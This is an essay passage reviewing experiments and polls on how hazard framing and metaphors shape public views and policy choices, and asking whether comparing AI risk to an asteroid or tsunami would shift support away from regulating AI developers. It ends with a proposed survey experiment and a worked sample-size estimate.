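*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments, which found that people judged the same outcome, such as a number of dead birds, more harshly when humans had caused it than when nature had. People also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. The researchers think that people's feelings about a hazard affect how they interpret new facts about it.

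If this applies to AI, comparing an AI catastrophe to an asteroid may weaken campaigners' case for how bad it would be. But the experiments measured how bad an outcome seemed, and people can find something less upsetting and still want to prevent it.

In the first study in *Donating to disaster victims* (Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, 2011), 76 adults read about a storm that had flooded a fictional island and left it facing famine. In one version, the dams were sound but the storm was unusually strong. In the other, officials had stolen some of the money for the dams. Willingness to donate averaged 5.31 out of 7 in the first version and 4.55 in the second, a gap of about half a standard deviation, which is fairly large but comes from a small sample.

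In their third study, 115 students read that either drought or armed conflict was the main cause of famine. Each received £3 in coins and could give some of it away. Those who read about conflict tended to blame the victims more and to think the victims were doing less to help themselves, and students with these views gave less.

Taken together, the two sets of experiments suggest that calling a disaster natural makes the harm seem less outrageous and its victims more deserving of help. For AI, that might mean less anger at developers and more sympathy for, say, a hospital that an AI-driven attack has shut down. Support would then shift from prevention towards relief, which is what critics of the comparison fear. However, neither team asked people to choose between prevention and relief. People also have more reason to blame the victims of a civil war, some of whom may have fought in it,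 than the victims of an AI accident who had nothing to do with the model.

People's existing beliefs also affect how they respond to a framing. In Chapman and Lickel's *Climate Change and Disasters* (2016), 211 people read about a famine caused by drought. Some read that climate change had caused the drought, while the others read nothing about climate change. Climate sceptics gave stronger justifications for not helping when the article blamed climate change. A reader who thinks AI risk is exaggerated might react similarly to an article that blames AI companies.

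### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on whether metaphors change people's policy choices are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version described crime as a beast and the other as a virus.

The researchers had first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus loose in a city. Everyone suggested catching the beast and then killing or caging it, while for the virus they wanted to find the source and stop the spread. Readers of the crime report showed a similar pattern. After the virus version, 56% wanted more law enforcement and 44% social reform, according to National Geographic. Readers of the beast version were about 20% more likely to suggest enforcement, according to *Study shows how metaphors shape the debate about crime fighting*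 (2011), a Stanford press release. When asked what had influenced them, most readers pointed to the crime statistics, and only 3% mentioned the metaphor.

This effect would be worrying for anyone who compares AI to a tsunami, but it has proved hard to reproduce. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They added a version that called crime a problem, with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people's views beforehand. They detected no effect from the metaphor, though reading about crime did change people's views. In the American experiment that measured views before and after, support for enforcement rose from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, whichever version people read.

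Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed the conflicting results on how one of the five possible answers, setting up neighbourhood watch programmes, was classified. People saw this as enforcement in 2011 but as closer to reform by 2014. After reclassifying it, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people who read the beast metaphor were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in the largest of Steen and colleagues' experiments and in their own new experiment. Under the old classification, the combined data had shown the opposite pattern.

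The reclassification is reasonable, because the researchers had asked a separate group of people what the answer meant. But an effect that changes direction depending on how one answer is interpreted is fragile. In another experiment, they removed the ambiguous answer and had 521 people choose between more police patrols and better education. Among people who read about crime as a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read about it as a virus. The paper reports a significant result, but its test was whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. The difference between the two groups is 7.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8.5, so the true effect could be zero.

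A metaphor probably has only a small effect, if any, on what people think should be done. The 2011 paper reported that the metaphor made a bigger difference than whether people were Democrats or Republicans. But in the 521-person experiment, the gap between the parties was 22 points, nearly three times the gap between the metaphors.

### Experiments on wording about AI

A recent experiment also found that describing AI in human-like language made little or no difference to people's answers about it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 Americans, 718 of whom had read seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before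 and after, including whether the user, the developer or the AI itself was most responsible for a harm.

The other 97 participants read articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially. As with crime, a text's subject seems to matter more than its metaphors. But the articles differed from the other texts in many ways, so the experiment can't show whether the nuclear comparison contributed to the shift. Hou and colleagues also note that a small effect could build up as people repeatedly encounter the same language.

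In April 2023, the polling company YouGov tested whether wording affects support for a policy by asking Americans about a six-month pause on some AI development. None of the versions of the question mentioned a natural disaster. Support was 57% when the question was asked without background, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause and their fears of "profound risks", and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. Only about 330 people answered each version, so these differences may be due to chance.

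The same poll comes close to testing whether listing AI with other threats changes how much people worry about it. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, without naming other causes, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. In the new poll, it asked 1,000 people about AI and eight other causes, including asteroids, alien invasion and an act of God, and again 46% were concerned about AI. There is no sign that the list made AI seem more or less worrying, but YouGov also changed several other things about the poll, which could have offset any effect of the list. YouGov didn't ask in either poll whether people wanted to regulate developers or stock up on food.

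### How the public ranks AI against asteroids

Results differ on which hazard is worse in surveys that include both, mainly because the questions were different. The table gives results from three YouGov polls. The likelihood figures come from 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023), a radio station's summary of the April 2023 poll.

| Poll | Question | Asteroids | AI |
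|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2022 | Should the government make contingency plans? | 57% | 43% |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Are you at least somewhat concerned that it will end humanity? | 37% | 46% |
| The same poll | Is it at least somewhat likely to? | 50% | 44% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Is it among the three likeliest causes of extinction? | 22% | 16% |

In April 2023, more people thought humanity was likely to be ended by an asteroid than by AI, but more were concerned about AI. This fits Siegrist and Sütterlin's finding that human-made hazards bother people more than natural ones. The reason could equally be that people expect the asteroid in a million years and the danger from AI within their lifetimes.

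The British figures are the only ones about what governments should do. Support for AI contingency plans had risen from 27% in 2016, a larger increase than for any other threat in the poll, but was still lower than support for asteroid plans. The pollsters asked about contingency plans for every threat, including nuclear war and the loss of bees, so people who wanted limits on AI companies had no way to say so.

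Specialists rate AI as a much greater extinction risk than asteroids. Even the tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at nearly 4,000 times Ord's estimate for asteroids. Many members of the public seem to see an asteroid strike as a serious prospect, so "as bad as an asteroid" may sound more alarming to them than to an astronomer.

People can believe AI is dangerous without making it a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A comparison that conveys only the severity of the risk may therefore do little to change what voters demand.

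### An experiment that would test the comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested whether comparing AI to an asteroid changes which measures people want, though one would not be hard to run. Participants would read the same account of AI risk, with the same odds and possible harm, except that it would compare AI to an asteroid for one group, a tsunami for a second and nuclear war for a third, and make no comparison for a fourth. The researchers would then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget among testing and licensing AI developers, monitoring for incidents, and emergency supplies.

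The crime studies suggest asking a separate group, before the main experiment, how they would deal with a literal asteroid or tsunami and whether they see each budget item as prevention or preparation. Otherwise an item like "monitoring" could be as hard to classify as the neighbourhood watch was in those studies. Participants in the main experiment could also rank who is responsible for a harm, as in Hou and colleagues' study, and choose between pairs of possible regulations. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already has such a choice task, with proposals that differ in aim (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international).

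The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that half of the people who read no comparison give most of their budget to controls on developers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points at the usual level of significance, each group would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people, or about 6,300 for the four groups.

If participants who read the asteroid comparison thought the danger just as serious as the others did but moved money from controlling developers to emergency supplies, the critics would have a point. If they spent more on controlling developers, Tegmark's image would be having its intended effect. Half of the participants in each group could also read a sentence saying that companies choose what to build and release. If that sentence removed any difference between the groups, people who write hazard lists could fix the problem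 by adding a note.

Members of the public don't write emergency plans or insurance policies, so the experiment should also include people who do. They know more about hazards and might be harder to sway, but they also see AI on hazard lists year after year. Few would have time to take part, and with 150 of them in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a shift of about 16 percentage points. That is roughly three times the effect Thibodeau and Boroditsky found for the beast metaphor.
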